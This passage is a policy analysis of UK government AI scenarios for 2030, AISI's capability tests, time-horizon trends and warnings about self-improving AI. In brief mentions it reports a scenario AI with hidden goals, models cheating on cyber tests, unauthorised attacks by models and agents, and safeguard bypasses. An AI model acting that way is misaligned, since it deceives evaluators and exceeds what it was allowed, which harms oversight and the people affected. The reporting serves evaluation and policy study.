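| Scenarios | Slow Burn; Open Frontier | Augmented Growth; Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
| General level | Outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks | Matches an average human at most cognitive tasks | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
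| Programming | Writes nearly all code | Writes all code | Has a substantial advantage over humans |
| Length of task | Work that would take an experienced person days, in some fields | Work that could take an experienced person a month or longer | Goals over any period |
| Learning after release | Basic | Uses stored knowledge and fairly regular retraining | Continuous |
| New ideas | Limited | Contributes several important insights | Compresses decades of breakthroughs into years |
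| AI research | Speeds it up but does not fully automate it | Automates a large proportion, with diminishing returns | Automates it, which causes rapid further improvement |
| Robots | Repetitive work in controlled places such as factories | Some work around people, mostly in industry | Complex work in many industries |

On the slow trajectory, AI outperforms experts in "verifiable domains", fields such as software engineering where a computer can check whether an answer is right. Skilled people remain better at strategy, negotiation, building relationships and sensitive judgements. AI performs about as well as a competent human assistant on well-defined tasks, and people still have to step in occasionally.

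Even in these scenarios, progress slows only after 2028. In Slow Burn, it slows because of limited computing power, the limits of current model designs and a shortage of data on specialised work. Job losses fall mainly on junior staff, and businesses adopt AI about as fast as they adopted electricity in the early twentieth century. In Open Frontier, conflict disrupts the supply of chips. Businesses turn to cheap "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run, and Chinese systems become the usual choice outside the United States and Europe. Criminals and hostile states also gain AI that can run cyberattack campaigns lasting weeks.

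Two of the scenarios follow the middle trajectory but describe very different economies. In Augmented Growth, AI can do most of what a remote worker does by 2030, but law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks. Unemployment stays stable, wages rise and the economy could grow by as much as a third over the 2030s. In Transformation Economy, AI can do the same work from 2029, and companies use it to replace people. Only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones, unemployment rises to recession levels, and much of the profit goes to two American companies.

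The capability score is 3 in both cases, so knowing exactly how good AI will be in 2030 would not be enough to predict a boom or a slump. In GO-Science's scenarios, the difference depends on how far companies replace staff with AI and who owns the systems. Policy can influence both of these more easily than it can influence the pace of research in California.

In Take-Off, leading AI systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. A partnership between the American government and the country's leading companies controls the best AIs. One of these AIs acquired hidden goals during training and now runs critical systems, because competition with China led people to dismiss the warning signs. Economic growth matches the boom after the Second World War, while unemployment rises above recession levels.

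| Second set | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

These scores come from the headings of the narratives. GO-Science's charts and its annex on changes differ in places. For example, Slow Burn scores 2 for access in the annex but 3 in the heading.

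GO-Science wrote that AI would outperform experts in 2029 if automated research set off a rapid acceleration, and it declined to estimate the chance of that, so neither mention of 2029 is a forecast. The date does show that officials from across government had discussed such an outcome as possible within three years.

### AGI before 2030 or much later

The evidence annex to the second set contains the fullest statement on the timing of AGI by the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) since 2023. It describes what would have to be true for AGI to come early or late but, unlike GO-Science's earlier paper, does not give a range of expert dates.

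AGI could come significantly later than 2030 if it needs a fundamental change in how developers build AI. The main possible obstacle is the transformer, the model design behind current systems, which may have limits that more computing power cannot overcome.

AGI could come before 2030 if developers can extend current methods quickly enough. GO-Science gave three examples of how this might happen. Models might keep improving as they use more computing power on each answer. Developers might find a way to reward good work during training in fields where computers can't check the answers, such as strategy or policy. Or skills that models learn in fields with checkable answers, such as mathematics, might carry over to these other fields.

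Evidence that training in mathematics and programming also makes models better at planning a merger or running a ministry would make an early AGI more likely. If mathematics scores rose for two years while strategic judgement did not improve, that would support the later date.

GO-Science then advised policymakers not to "over-fixate" on AGI. It repeated its reasons from 2023 but added a forecast that AI close to human level would probably emerge in "certain key strategic domains" before others, within the next few years. It did not name the domains.

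The definition of AGI in GO-Science's glossary still requires human-level ability at only *most* cognitive tasks, which AI reaches on the middle trajectory. By that definition, AGI exists by 2030 in three of the five scenarios, although GO-Science does not draw attention to this. The evidence annex uses a stricter definition from researchers outside government, under which AGI can perform *any* cognitive task that a human can. Only the Take-Off scenario comes close to meeting it. A journalist could therefore cite the same document to report that most official scenarios include AGI by 2030, or that at most one does.

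### Why the scores do not compare across the sets

The Government Office for Science moved the whole capability scale upwards between the two sets of scenarios, so the fall in the average score from 3.6 to 2.6 does not show that officials had become less impressed with AI. The Office explained that 1 and 5 are relative to the present, so a capability score of 1 in the 2026 set still means systems "substantially more capable than those available today".

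The lowest level on the 2023 scale was AI that only responds to requests, under supervision. By June 2026, GO-Science was describing the systems already in use as increasingly autonomous agents that could plan and carry out longer tasks with little human help. AI in use had passed the lowest level on the 2023 scale more than three years before 2030.

The individual scenarios changed in the same direction. Slow Burn replaced AI Disappoints because, in GO-Science's words, AI is "unlikely to conclusively disappoint", even if the highest capabilities take longer to arrive. Open Frontier replaced the "Wild West" scenario and scores 1 for capability, down from 3, even though its systems are more capable. They outperform experts in software engineering and cybersecurity, whereas those in the "Wild West" were notable mainly for convincing fakes of text, video and voices.

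Task length shows the change most clearly. In the first set, only the supposed AGI of the Knife Edge scenario could work on one task for days or weeks. In the second, AI on the slow trajectory completes tasks that would take an experienced person days, at least in fields with checkable answers. The first measure is how long the AI works and the second is how long a person would take, and a machine may finish a person's week of work in an hour. Even so, by 2026 the least advanced scenario included long tasks, which only the most advanced had included in 2023.

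GO-Science merged Unpredictable Advanced AI into the Knife Edge scenario to make Take-Off, the most advanced scenario in the new set. In Knife Edge, experts feared that an AGI might start to improve itself out of control, whereas in Take-Off, AI has already automated AI research and set off rapid improvement. Repeated self-improvement thus moved from a wildcard, "not likely" by 2030, to one of the five main scenarios. Take-Off still falls short of the old wildcard, in which AI exceeded all humans at all tasks.

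The Augmented Growth scenario has no counterpart in the first set. GO-Science refused to include any largely favourable future in 2023, but later added this one to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. The second set therefore presents a more hopeful view of AI's possible effects on the economy, along with a more alarming view of how capable AI might become.

### The slow trajectory compared with late 2026

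The slow trajectory is meant to describe the least capable AI that officials considered plausible for 2030. Comparing it with the AI of late 2026 is therefore a good test of the whole set of scenarios. If today's systems have already reached that level, the slow trajectory is too cautious.

The gap looks small for programming. In the slow trajectory, AI writes nearly all code by 2030. When the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) discussed how developers already used AI, it cited a 2025 CNBC report in which Microsoft's chief executive said AI wrote up to 30% of the company's code. Coding agents have improved greatly since then. GO-Science did not specify whose code the trajectory refers to, which matters because companies that build AI will adopt it long before a hospital trust or a small manufacturer does. If AI wrote a very high share of the code at one AI company, that would show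 the technology is good enough, but the rest of the economy might not have adopted it yet.

Task length leads to a similar conclusion. The 12-hour time horizon that GO-Science reported for February 2026 is already a day and a half of skilled work, although the 50% success rate is lower than an employer would want. The slow trajectory still allows for two more years of progress before a slowdown after 2028. If AI was close to "days" of work before those two years began, either the slowdown would have to come sooner or the systems of 2030 would be better than GO-Science described.

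AI's ability to produce novel insights is harder to judge. On the slow trajectory, it is still limited in 2030. GO-Science also left mathematics off its list of fields where AI outperforms experts on this trajectory, and included it only where progress continues. Each open mathematical problem that AI solves is therefore evidence against the slow trajectory, because there was no existing proof for the AI to copy.

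Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a formal proof line by line, so developers can give a model millions of attempts and reward the ones that work. GO-Science warned that progress in mathematics and programming might not carry over to tasks such as forming a hypothesis or designing an experiment, where a good answer may take months to recognise. New proofs are strong evidence that AI can have original ideas, but much weaker evidence that it can choose a strategy for a company.

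The best evidence for the slow trajectory comes from tests of whole jobs. The best score on the test of freelance projects, 41.3%, is approaching the middle trajectory, in which AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks. But that test left out dealing with clients, and none of the models that Epoch AI tried on its own work met its standard for an employee. These results fit the slow trajectory well, since in it AI does excellent work on well-defined tasks but people are still needed for tasks that are open-ended or depend on relationships.

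By late 2026, AI still had most of the weaknesses that GO-Science projected for 2030 on the slow trajectory, and in some fields it already nearly matched the projected strengths. A department that takes Slow Burn to mean that little will change would be preparing for conditions that have largely arrived. It would do better to treat Slow Burn as the minimum change to expect, and to ask what happens to its plans if AI gets no better at judgement but becomes much cheaper and more widely used.

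### Whether scenarios without probabilities can be wrong

GO-Science gives no likelihoods for its scenarios, and it adds that the real future will contain elements of every scenario and may move from one to another. Almost anything that happens by 2030 will therefore resemble some part of the set. This makes the scenarios harder to prove wrong than a forecast with probabilities, so a critic can fairly ask what officials have committed themselves to.

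GO-Science made a stronger claim than the critic acknowledges, because by choosing the ends of each scale it implied that the plausible outcomes for 2030 lie between them. For the first set, that claim has already proved partly wrong, since capability had passed the bottom of the scale by 2026.

For the first set, the Government Office for Science also described events in 2025 that would lead to each scenario. Readers can now check those events against the evidence it gathered for the second set.

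| Scenario | Turning point for 2025 | What GO-Science reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Investors pull out and cause a brief financial crisis | Outside funding for AI companies rose by more than 200% in 2025 |
| AI "Wild West" | Cheap, capable AI from authoritarian states goes on sale worldwide | The Chinese company DeepSeek released a low-cost system in January 2025, and China now leads in open-weight models |
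| AI Disrupts the Workforce | A shortage of data centres pushes developers towards narrow systems | General-purpose systems became more autonomous |
| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | A new model design removes doubts about further progress | Models that reason before answering brought large gains, but still use the transformer |

The "Wild West" scenario did best and "AI Disappoints" did worst. This scoring is rough, because GO-Science offered the events as illustrations and a scenario could still come true by another route. But it shows that scenarios can be informative without probabilities if they include dated events. The second set has fewer dated events. It mentions a market correction in 2028 and a slowdown after that year, but doesn't list turning points. GO-Science advises departments to work out for themselves how to tell which future is approaching, so thirteen government bodies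 could each end up watching different indicators.

The objection has more force when money is involved. Suppose a £5 billion retraining programme is worthwhile only in Transformation Economy. A chancellor might well pay for it if that future had a 40% chance, but almost certainly not if it had a 1% chance. The scenarios cannot help with this choice. GO-Science's usual answer is to look for measures useful in every scenario, and in 2023 it suggested AI skills, work on bias and international cooperation. That is good advice for cheap measures, but expensive ones tend to be worthwhile in some futures and wasteful in others, and ministers most need help with those decisions.

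GO-Science's claim that more data cannot resolve this kind of uncertainty is also too strong. Its own annex recommends further modelling and tracking of trends to learn whether technical limits would prevent the futures it describes, which only makes sense if data can narrow the range. The government had already used the intelligence analysts' probability yardstick in its short paper on generative AI in October 2023. GO-Science could have attached phrases from that yardstick to its three trajectories and revised them each year.

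There is still good reason to be cautious about attaching probabilities to long-range scenarios. The first scenarios looked nearly seven years ahead, while the intelligence-style judgements looked only about eighteen months ahead. If GO-Science had published probabilities in 2023, departments might have planned only for the most likely scenario, which events might soon have overtaken. Presenting several plausible futures without ranking them makes it harder to ignore the uncomfortable ones.

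Departments that are given scenarios without probabilities judge for themselves which are likely. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the second set, it treated high AI capability as "a baseline assumption rather than a variable". Its officials decided that advanced AI was no longer in doubt, and that the question for health and care was how Britain would use and govern it. They kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and dropped both scenarios in which progress slows. GO-Science published the exercise as an example for others to follow.

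This planning assumption is unusually direct evidence of what one part of government was prepared to take for granted. It comes from a single exercise by officials, so it does not show that the health secretary agreed. The exercise also left out a scenario that a health service needs to test, in which AI progress slows and the promised savings never arrive. That may be the most harmful outcome for hospitals if they come to rely on AI to shorten waiting lists.

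## What the government's own testing found about the pace of progress

The consultations and scenarios drew mainly on outside experts and published research. From 2023 the government also tested models itself, first through the Frontier AI Taskforce and then through AISI. By the end of 2025 these tests had produced a measured rate of progress, which the government lacked at the time of the Bletchley summit.

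### One researcher in June 2023

When Ian Hogarth arrived as chair of the Taskforce in June 2023, DSIT had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join. Hogarth gave these figures in the Frontier AI Taskforce's *first progress report*, published on 7 September 2023, to explain why he was hiring. He argued that AI systems that could write better software or model biology might also increase threats to cybersecurity and biosecurity. He said a neutral third party had to test for this, because otherwise companies would be "marking their own homework".

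Hogarth also quoted Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who had said that nobody in government could get AI right. Hogarth replied that this could not be true if society was to cope with "this rate of progress in AI". In the Frontier AI Taskforce's *second progress report*, published on 30 October, he wrote that the government needed to keep pace with AI and that somebody independent should assess new models before and after release. The reports show that the Taskforce's leaders thought AI was moving too fast for the state to rely on other people's tests, but not how fast they thought it was moving.

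The team grew quickly. Hogarth counted 50 years of collective frontier AI experience after 11 weeks and 150 years by the end of October, when the team had 11 partner organisations (Hogarth, 2023). One early partner was ARC Evals, the non-profit that later became METR. The team, by then renamed AISI, announced in its *Third progress report* of February 2024 that it had begun testing models before release. By May it had more than 30 technical researchers, according to its *Fourth progress report*.

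### Measuring a time horizon

AISI took its main measure of pace from METR, which explains the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to complete each task as quickly as they can. It defines the length of the task as the geometric mean of the successful times, which reduces the effect of a few very slow attempts. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.

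METR then gives an AI system six attempts at each task. Success usually becomes rarer as tasks get longer, so METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, a system has a 50% chance of success on a two-hour task, where t/h is 1. The chance rises to 80% when t/h is a quarter, so the system's 80% time horizon is 30 minutes. A time horizon quoted without its success rate is therefore incomplete.

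An AI agent with a two-hour time horizon can succeed consistently at some two-hour tasks and fail consistently at others. METR gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Researchers find the doubling time by plotting the time horizons of the leading models against their release dates and fitting an exponential curve. The curve assumes a constant doubling time, so a change of pace shows up only when they fit a new curve to more recent models.

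### The first public results

The AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first overview of its testing, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025. It focused on leading language models released between 2022 and October 2025. In most tests, each model attempted each task ten times. The tests included automatically marked questions, long written laboratory plans, simulated computer networks and studies of how much AI helped human volunteers. AISI did not name the models or companies behind the results.

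| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks for someone early in their career | Under 9% success, late 2023 | 50%, 2025 |
| Length of cyber task completed half the time | Under 10 minutes, early 2023 | Over an hour, mid-2025 |
| Software tasks that take an expert at least an hour | Under 5% success, late 2023 | Over 40%, mid-2025 |
| Open-ended biology questions, compared with experts' score | 40% below, 2022 | 60% above, 2025 |
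| Simplified self-replication tasks | Under 5% success, early 2023 | Over 60%, summer 2025 |

AISI's biology test had more than 280 difficult questions, on which experts with PhDs or similar experience scored 38%. The best model's score was 60% higher in relative terms, or about 61%. Models did better at troubleshooting laboratory experiments, where the best scored roughly 83%, almost 90% above the experts' 44%.

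In biology tests, non-experts who used frontier models to write a plan for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. AISI also checked some AI-written plans in a laboratory. But models struggled to design a plasmid, a circular piece of DNA, from start to finish. They could find the sequences they needed but might join them in the wrong order.

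The cyber results were similarly uneven. In 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete tasks requiring more than ten years of human experience. But models did poorly when they had to attack a simulated network in several stages, completed in order. On self-replication, the best models could obtain money and computing power in simplified tests but had more trouble copying themselves onto new machines and staying there.

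AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. It called this an upper bound, so the true doubling time could have been shorter. Ministers were aware of the figure, since it was among the headline findings listed in the UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, which quoted Kanishka Narayan. The government also said in its factsheet that the findings would inform policy decisions. The eight-month figure is therefore better evidence of the information ministers had than a scenario with a disclaimer, although Narayan did not say what he expected to follow from it.

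### The pace picks up in 2026

The eight-month estimate soon looked too slow. In February 2026 AISI's staff made a new internal estimate for cyber tasks, covering the period since the first reasoning models appeared in late 2024, and put the doubling time at 4.7 months. AISI published this in May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Part of the government knew of the faster trend about three months before the public.

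By then, two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had beaten even the faster trend. AISI said it was unclear whether they were exceptions or the start of a new trend. A later version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing long attacks. It completed one, a 32-step attack on a corporate network, in six of ten attempts, and the other, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. AISI received this version after it had first tested the model, so progress can happen between the releases that outsiders track.

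AISI's estimate of the doubling time, calculated before Mythos Preview, stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results for software since late 2024. Lyptus Research, a firm that tested AI on hacking tasks with the help of ten security professionals, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024 (The Decoder, *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*). These estimates use different tasks and success rates, but all fall between roughly four and six months.

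AISI then found that the result depends partly on how much computing power it gives the AI, measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. It had allowed 2.5 million tokens per task for its 4.7-month estimate, to keep results comparable over time. In AISI's earlier tests, larger allowances had rarely helped, because models lost track of the task or could not recover from mistakes. From about November 2025, new models began to make good use of allowances 10 to 50 times larger.

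In mid-2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that, for models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. The larger allowance raised the 80% time horizon of the leading models from roughly two hours to 14 hours. If the same 60% applied to the whole period since late 2024, the doubling time would fall from 4.7 months to about three months, although AISI did not make that calculation.

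Neither allowance gives a single correct rate. A small allowance is a reasonable guide to what an ordinary criminal might do cheaply, while a hostile state could pay for a much larger one. Tokens are also getting cheaper, so today's expensive tests suggest what many more people will be able to afford to do later.

In July 2026 AISI reported that recent open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If the shorter gap holds, officials who see a dangerous cyber ability in a new closed model will have about four to seven months before anyone can download a model with the same ability.

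### Seven months or three

In June 2026 the Government Office for Science used METR's work twice in *AI Scenarios 2030*, and the two results seem to conflict. The introduction gives a 50% time horizon for software that rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. The evidence annex has the length of tasks AI can complete doubling about every seven months.

The introduction implies a much shorter doubling time:

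1. Twelve hours is 720 minutes, which is 180 times as long as 4 minutes.
2. Doubling something about 7.5 times makes it 180 times as large (2^7.5 ≈ 181).
3. March 2024 to February 2026 is 23 months, and 23 divided by 7.5 is about 3.1 months.

If the time horizon had doubled every seven months from March 2024, it would have reached only about 39 minutes by February 2026.

The figures differ mainly because they cover different periods. METR based its older estimate of seven months on models released from 2019 to early 2025. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* drew attention to the faster growth METR found when it updated its figures in early 2026. The tenfold annual growth in the post's title means a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

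The calculation from GO-Science's two figures also depends entirely on the first and last models, and the last measurement was very uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR gave a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 12-hour estimate. The doubling time is about 2.3 months with 66 hours as the end point and about 3.6 months with 5.3 hours, which is still well below seven months.

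*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, gives another reason to treat the three-month figure with caution. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those that take 30, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The rise from 4 minutes to 30 accounts for almost three of the 7.5 doublings in GO-Science's example, so some of the growth since March 2024 was unusually easy to achieve.

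The choice of doubling time makes a large difference over two years. The table starts from the 12-hour time horizon of February 2026 and counts a working month as 160 hours.

| Doubling time | Growth over two years | Time horizon in February 2028 | Date it reaches a working month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 256 times | 3,072 hours, about a year and a half of full-time work | January 2027 |
| 5 months | 28 times | 334 hours, about two months of full-time work | September 2027 |
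| 7 months | 11 times | 129 hours, about three weeks of full-time work | April 2028 |

Even at the slowest rate, AI would complete month-long software tasks half the time by spring 2028. GO-Science's middle trajectory for 2030 includes tasks of that length. But GO-Science said it did not build its scenarios by extending any single benchmark, and an AI that fails at half its tasks would not fit this scenario, in which errors are rare.

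For planning from 2026, a doubling time of five months is a better choice than seven. It is close to the recent results from AISI, METR and Lyptus Research, and it avoids relying on just two models. Seven months remained the usual figure in government papers. In January 2026 the UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* used it for coding, cybersecurity and research. GO-Science used it again in June, a month after AISI had published its estimate of 4.7 months for cyber, even though AISI staff had worked on the scenarios. A department that relied on the annex would have expected an 11-fold increase over two years, when the government's own tests implied growth nearer 30-fold in at least one important field.

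### How far the trend can be trusted

The measured rate of progress is more reliable than the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent analysis, reworked METR's results to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow. An error that affects all tasks equally raises or lowers every model's time horizon but has little effect on the trend, although a bias that affected only the long tasks could still change it.

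The evidence is weakest for long tasks. AISI had only six cyber tasks of eight hours or more, the longest of them 12 hours, and few human completion times for those six. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test could not measure how far it had passed the top of the scale. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more to 31, but by May METR was still warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

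METR added much longer tasks in November 2026. By then, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) had described AI's abilities as improving fast and harder to measure. Governments may end up with the least precise measurements of the models that matter most.

The tasks are also tidier than most work. METR's tasks have clear instructions and a result that a computer can check. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or outside contractor could do in two hours, because somebody who already knew the project might need much less time. METR also found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic checks. AISI's cyber ranges have a similar weakness, since the networks have no active defenders and the attacker starts with access to them.

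The November 2026 update included some tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at assessing philosophical arguments. These are only two kinds of task, but the results are a reason not to assume that a month-long time horizon in software means AI can do a month of any office job.

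Unreliability matters more when tasks depend on each other. If an AI succeeds at each task 80% of the time and cannot go back to correct mistakes, it will complete a sequence of ten only about 11% of the time. At 50%, it will do so about once in a thousand attempts. An employer can accept a lower success rate if mistakes are easy to spot, as they often are in programming. A 50% success rate is much more useful to a hacker, who can try again, than to a hospital.

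Some testing errors make AI look more capable than it is. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability tests. A model that finds a shortcut to the answer may pass without the skill the task was meant to measure, and if evaluators miss this, its time horizon will be overestimated. METR looks for such shortcuts and has people review suspicious results. Small token allowances and simple supporting software make AI look less capable than it is, and AISI thought in 2025 that it might generally be underestimating models' maximum capabilities.

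The trend may not continue. GO-Science noted that much of the growth in time horizons might come from equally rapid growth in computing power, and might slow if computing power grew more slowly. AISI described its curve as neither a prediction nor a fixed law. But cautious extrapolations have also been wrong. In January 2026 Cotra's central forecast for the longest software time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, up from five, and Cotra already thought her software forecasts were much too conservative.

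### Access and independence

The AI Security Institute (AISI) depends on the companies whose models it tests. In 2023 Hogarth wrote that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had promised the Taskforce "deep model access". By December 2025 AISI was describing more limited access. Companies let it send questions and tasks to their models, sometimes before release, but often did not let it fine-tune them. Fine-tuning is further training that can bring out abilities ordinary questions miss. AISI listed this limit among the reasons it might underestimate what models can do.

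The arrangements are also voluntary, the word AISI used in September 2025 for its work with Anthropic and OpenAI. A company could delay access to its best model, or use a system internally without showing it to AISI. AISI's trend would then describe only the models that companies chose to share, and the government would learn late about the most advanced ones.

Relying on goodwill may also make a tester cautious about what it publishes. AISI left companies' names out of the *Trends Report*, and it has recruited senior staff from Google DeepMind, whose models it may have to judge. The UK government calls AISI's testing independent and, in the same list, promises close collaboration with developers. Collaboration helps when a company needs to fix a flaw AISI has found, but it is more awkward when AISI has to tell the public that a company's model is dangerous.

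By October 2026 the political magazine *The House* was asking whether AISI was still fit for purpose. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, credited the institute with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China, but described it as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grew.

AISI answered doubts about access in its review of 2025, writing that developers continue to work with it because its tests are "rigorous, reproducible and grounded in real‑world risk". That may explain why companies cooperate, but it leaves open what the government would do if one stopped.

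AISI's record is a better defence of its independence. It reported that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models had. It has also been open about its own failures. When AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test in 2026, AISI disclosed the incident and later published an investigation. An institute mainly concerned with pleasing developers or protecting its own reputation would have had reason to keep quiet.

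Doubts about AISI's access to models therefore matter more for timelines than doubts about its independence. There is little sign that AISI has softened its results, but it cannot test models it has no access to.

### No date for AGI

The AI Security Institute (AISI) does not appear to have published a date for AGI. The closest it came in the *Trends Report* was to call it "plausible" that the trend would lead to AGI or similarly transformative AI "in the coming years". It gave no range of years or probability, and told readers not to treat the report as a forecast. In May 2026 AISI added that its evidence on cyber did not show when AI would reach any particular level of capability.

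Estimating a date for AGI from these measurements requires assumptions about how long a task AI must complete, how reliably, and how far success in cybersecurity and software carries over to other work. AISI's glossary, much like GO-Science, defines AGI as human-level ability at most cognitive tasks, and no length of cyber task corresponds to that. In the table above, changing the doubling time from three months to seven delays month-long software tasks by only 15 months. Uncertainty about whether these skills extend to negotiating a contract or running a hospital ward could move the date of AGI by much more.

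## Official warnings about AI that improves itself

Extending a trend in time horizons assumes that AI keeps improving at a steady pace. If AI did much of the work of building better AI, each new model could speed up progress, and AGI could arrive well before the trend suggested.

The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, published in October 2023 before the Bletchley summit, said that automating AI research could bring very capable systems sooner and leave less time to prepare for them. Officials had little to measure at the time, because AI agents often failed at simple web research. GO-Science classed repeated self-improvement as unlikely by 2030 in its first scenarios, but by June 2026 it had made automated research the cause of its Take-Off scenario. In November 2026 AISI told the prime minister that companies were already using AI to build their next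 models.

### How AI could speed up its own development

AISI's *Technical primer*, a guide for general readers published on 30 November 2026, distinguishes "AI R&D automation", the growing use of AI for research and development, from recursive self-improvement, the full automation of that work. AISI reported that AI R&D automation was well under way. Agents write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects AI also proposes and tests its own ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

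The feedback loop has four steps:

1. A company gives its best model some of the work of AI research.
2. Its researchers test more ideas in the same time.
3. The company finishes a more capable model sooner than it otherwise would.
4. The new model takes on more of the research, and the loop starts again.

A company can repeat this loop several times with people still in charge, so AI could double the pace of progress without any recursive self-improvement. AISI's concern in the primer applies in either case. Dangerous abilities in hacking or biology might arrive sooner, and developers and governments might not have time to measure them, assess the risks and test safeguards.

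AISI also noted that progress could slow down as well as speed up. Suppose the first generation of AI takes 12 months to develop, each generation multiplies the speed of research by s, and each improvement takes d times as much research as the one before. Generation n then takes 12 × (d/s)^(n−1) months, so progress slows down if d is greater than s and speeds up if d is less than s. The numbers in the table are invented, with s = 2 (each generation doubles the speed of research).

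| Research needed for each improvement | First generation | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same (d = 1) | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months |
| Doubles (d = 2) | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Triples (d = 3) | 12 months | 18 months | 27 months | 40.5 months |

Four generations take less than two years in the first row and more than eight in the last. Evidence that AI speeds up research is therefore not enough to predict a take-off. The outcome also depends on how quickly new improvements become harder to find, and nobody has a reliable estimate of that for AI that does most of the research.

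Computing power is another possible limit. In *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), Forethought asked five researchers from leading AI companies to imagine that 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, replaced every employee. This would give a company 900 times as much thinking. Forethought concluded from the interviews that computing power for experiments would probably still be a bottleneck, because researchers often have to run experiments that use a lot of it to find better algorithms.

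Experiments also take time, and adding researchers does not shorten a three-week training run. If a project is half programming and half waiting for results, an AI that programs 100 times as fast makes the whole project only about twice as fast, and even infinitely fast programming would no more than double its speed.

Good judgement about which experiments to run would ease both limits, since a researcher who picks the right three experiments doesn't need to run thirty. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement* treats this "research taste" as a separate skill from software engineering. It says AI shows signs of fast improvement in research taste too, but the evidence is less clear than for software. This is to be expected, because a computer can't check a choice of research direction as quickly as it can check code.

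*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, gives these limits less weight. Only thousands of people work on frontier AI research, and because companies can copy AI systems and run them in parallel, automation could add the equivalent of millions more. GovAI cites preliminary evidence that the loop could overcome both diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate. The researchers Forethought interviewed disagreed, and thought computing power would limit the gains from even a 900-fold increase in thinking. This disagreement will be hard to settle until AI does far more of the research than it does now.

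### AISI's letter to the prime minister

The government's most direct warning about self-improving AI was *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), by AISI directors Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. The four-page letter is dated Sunday 29 November, and Downing Street published it the next afternoon, when Burnham appeared before the House of Commons Liaison Committee. AISI published its primer the same day, so it had presumably prepared for public attention.

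Burnham read two passages of the letter to the committee. Liam Byrne, the MP who had asked him about AI, published a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). In the first passage, AISI stated that companies were using AI to build their next models, "with evidence that this is accelerating development". It said it was "highly uncertain" how far this would go and whether AI could ever build more capable AI without any human involvement. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, also quotes the letter as saying that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months".

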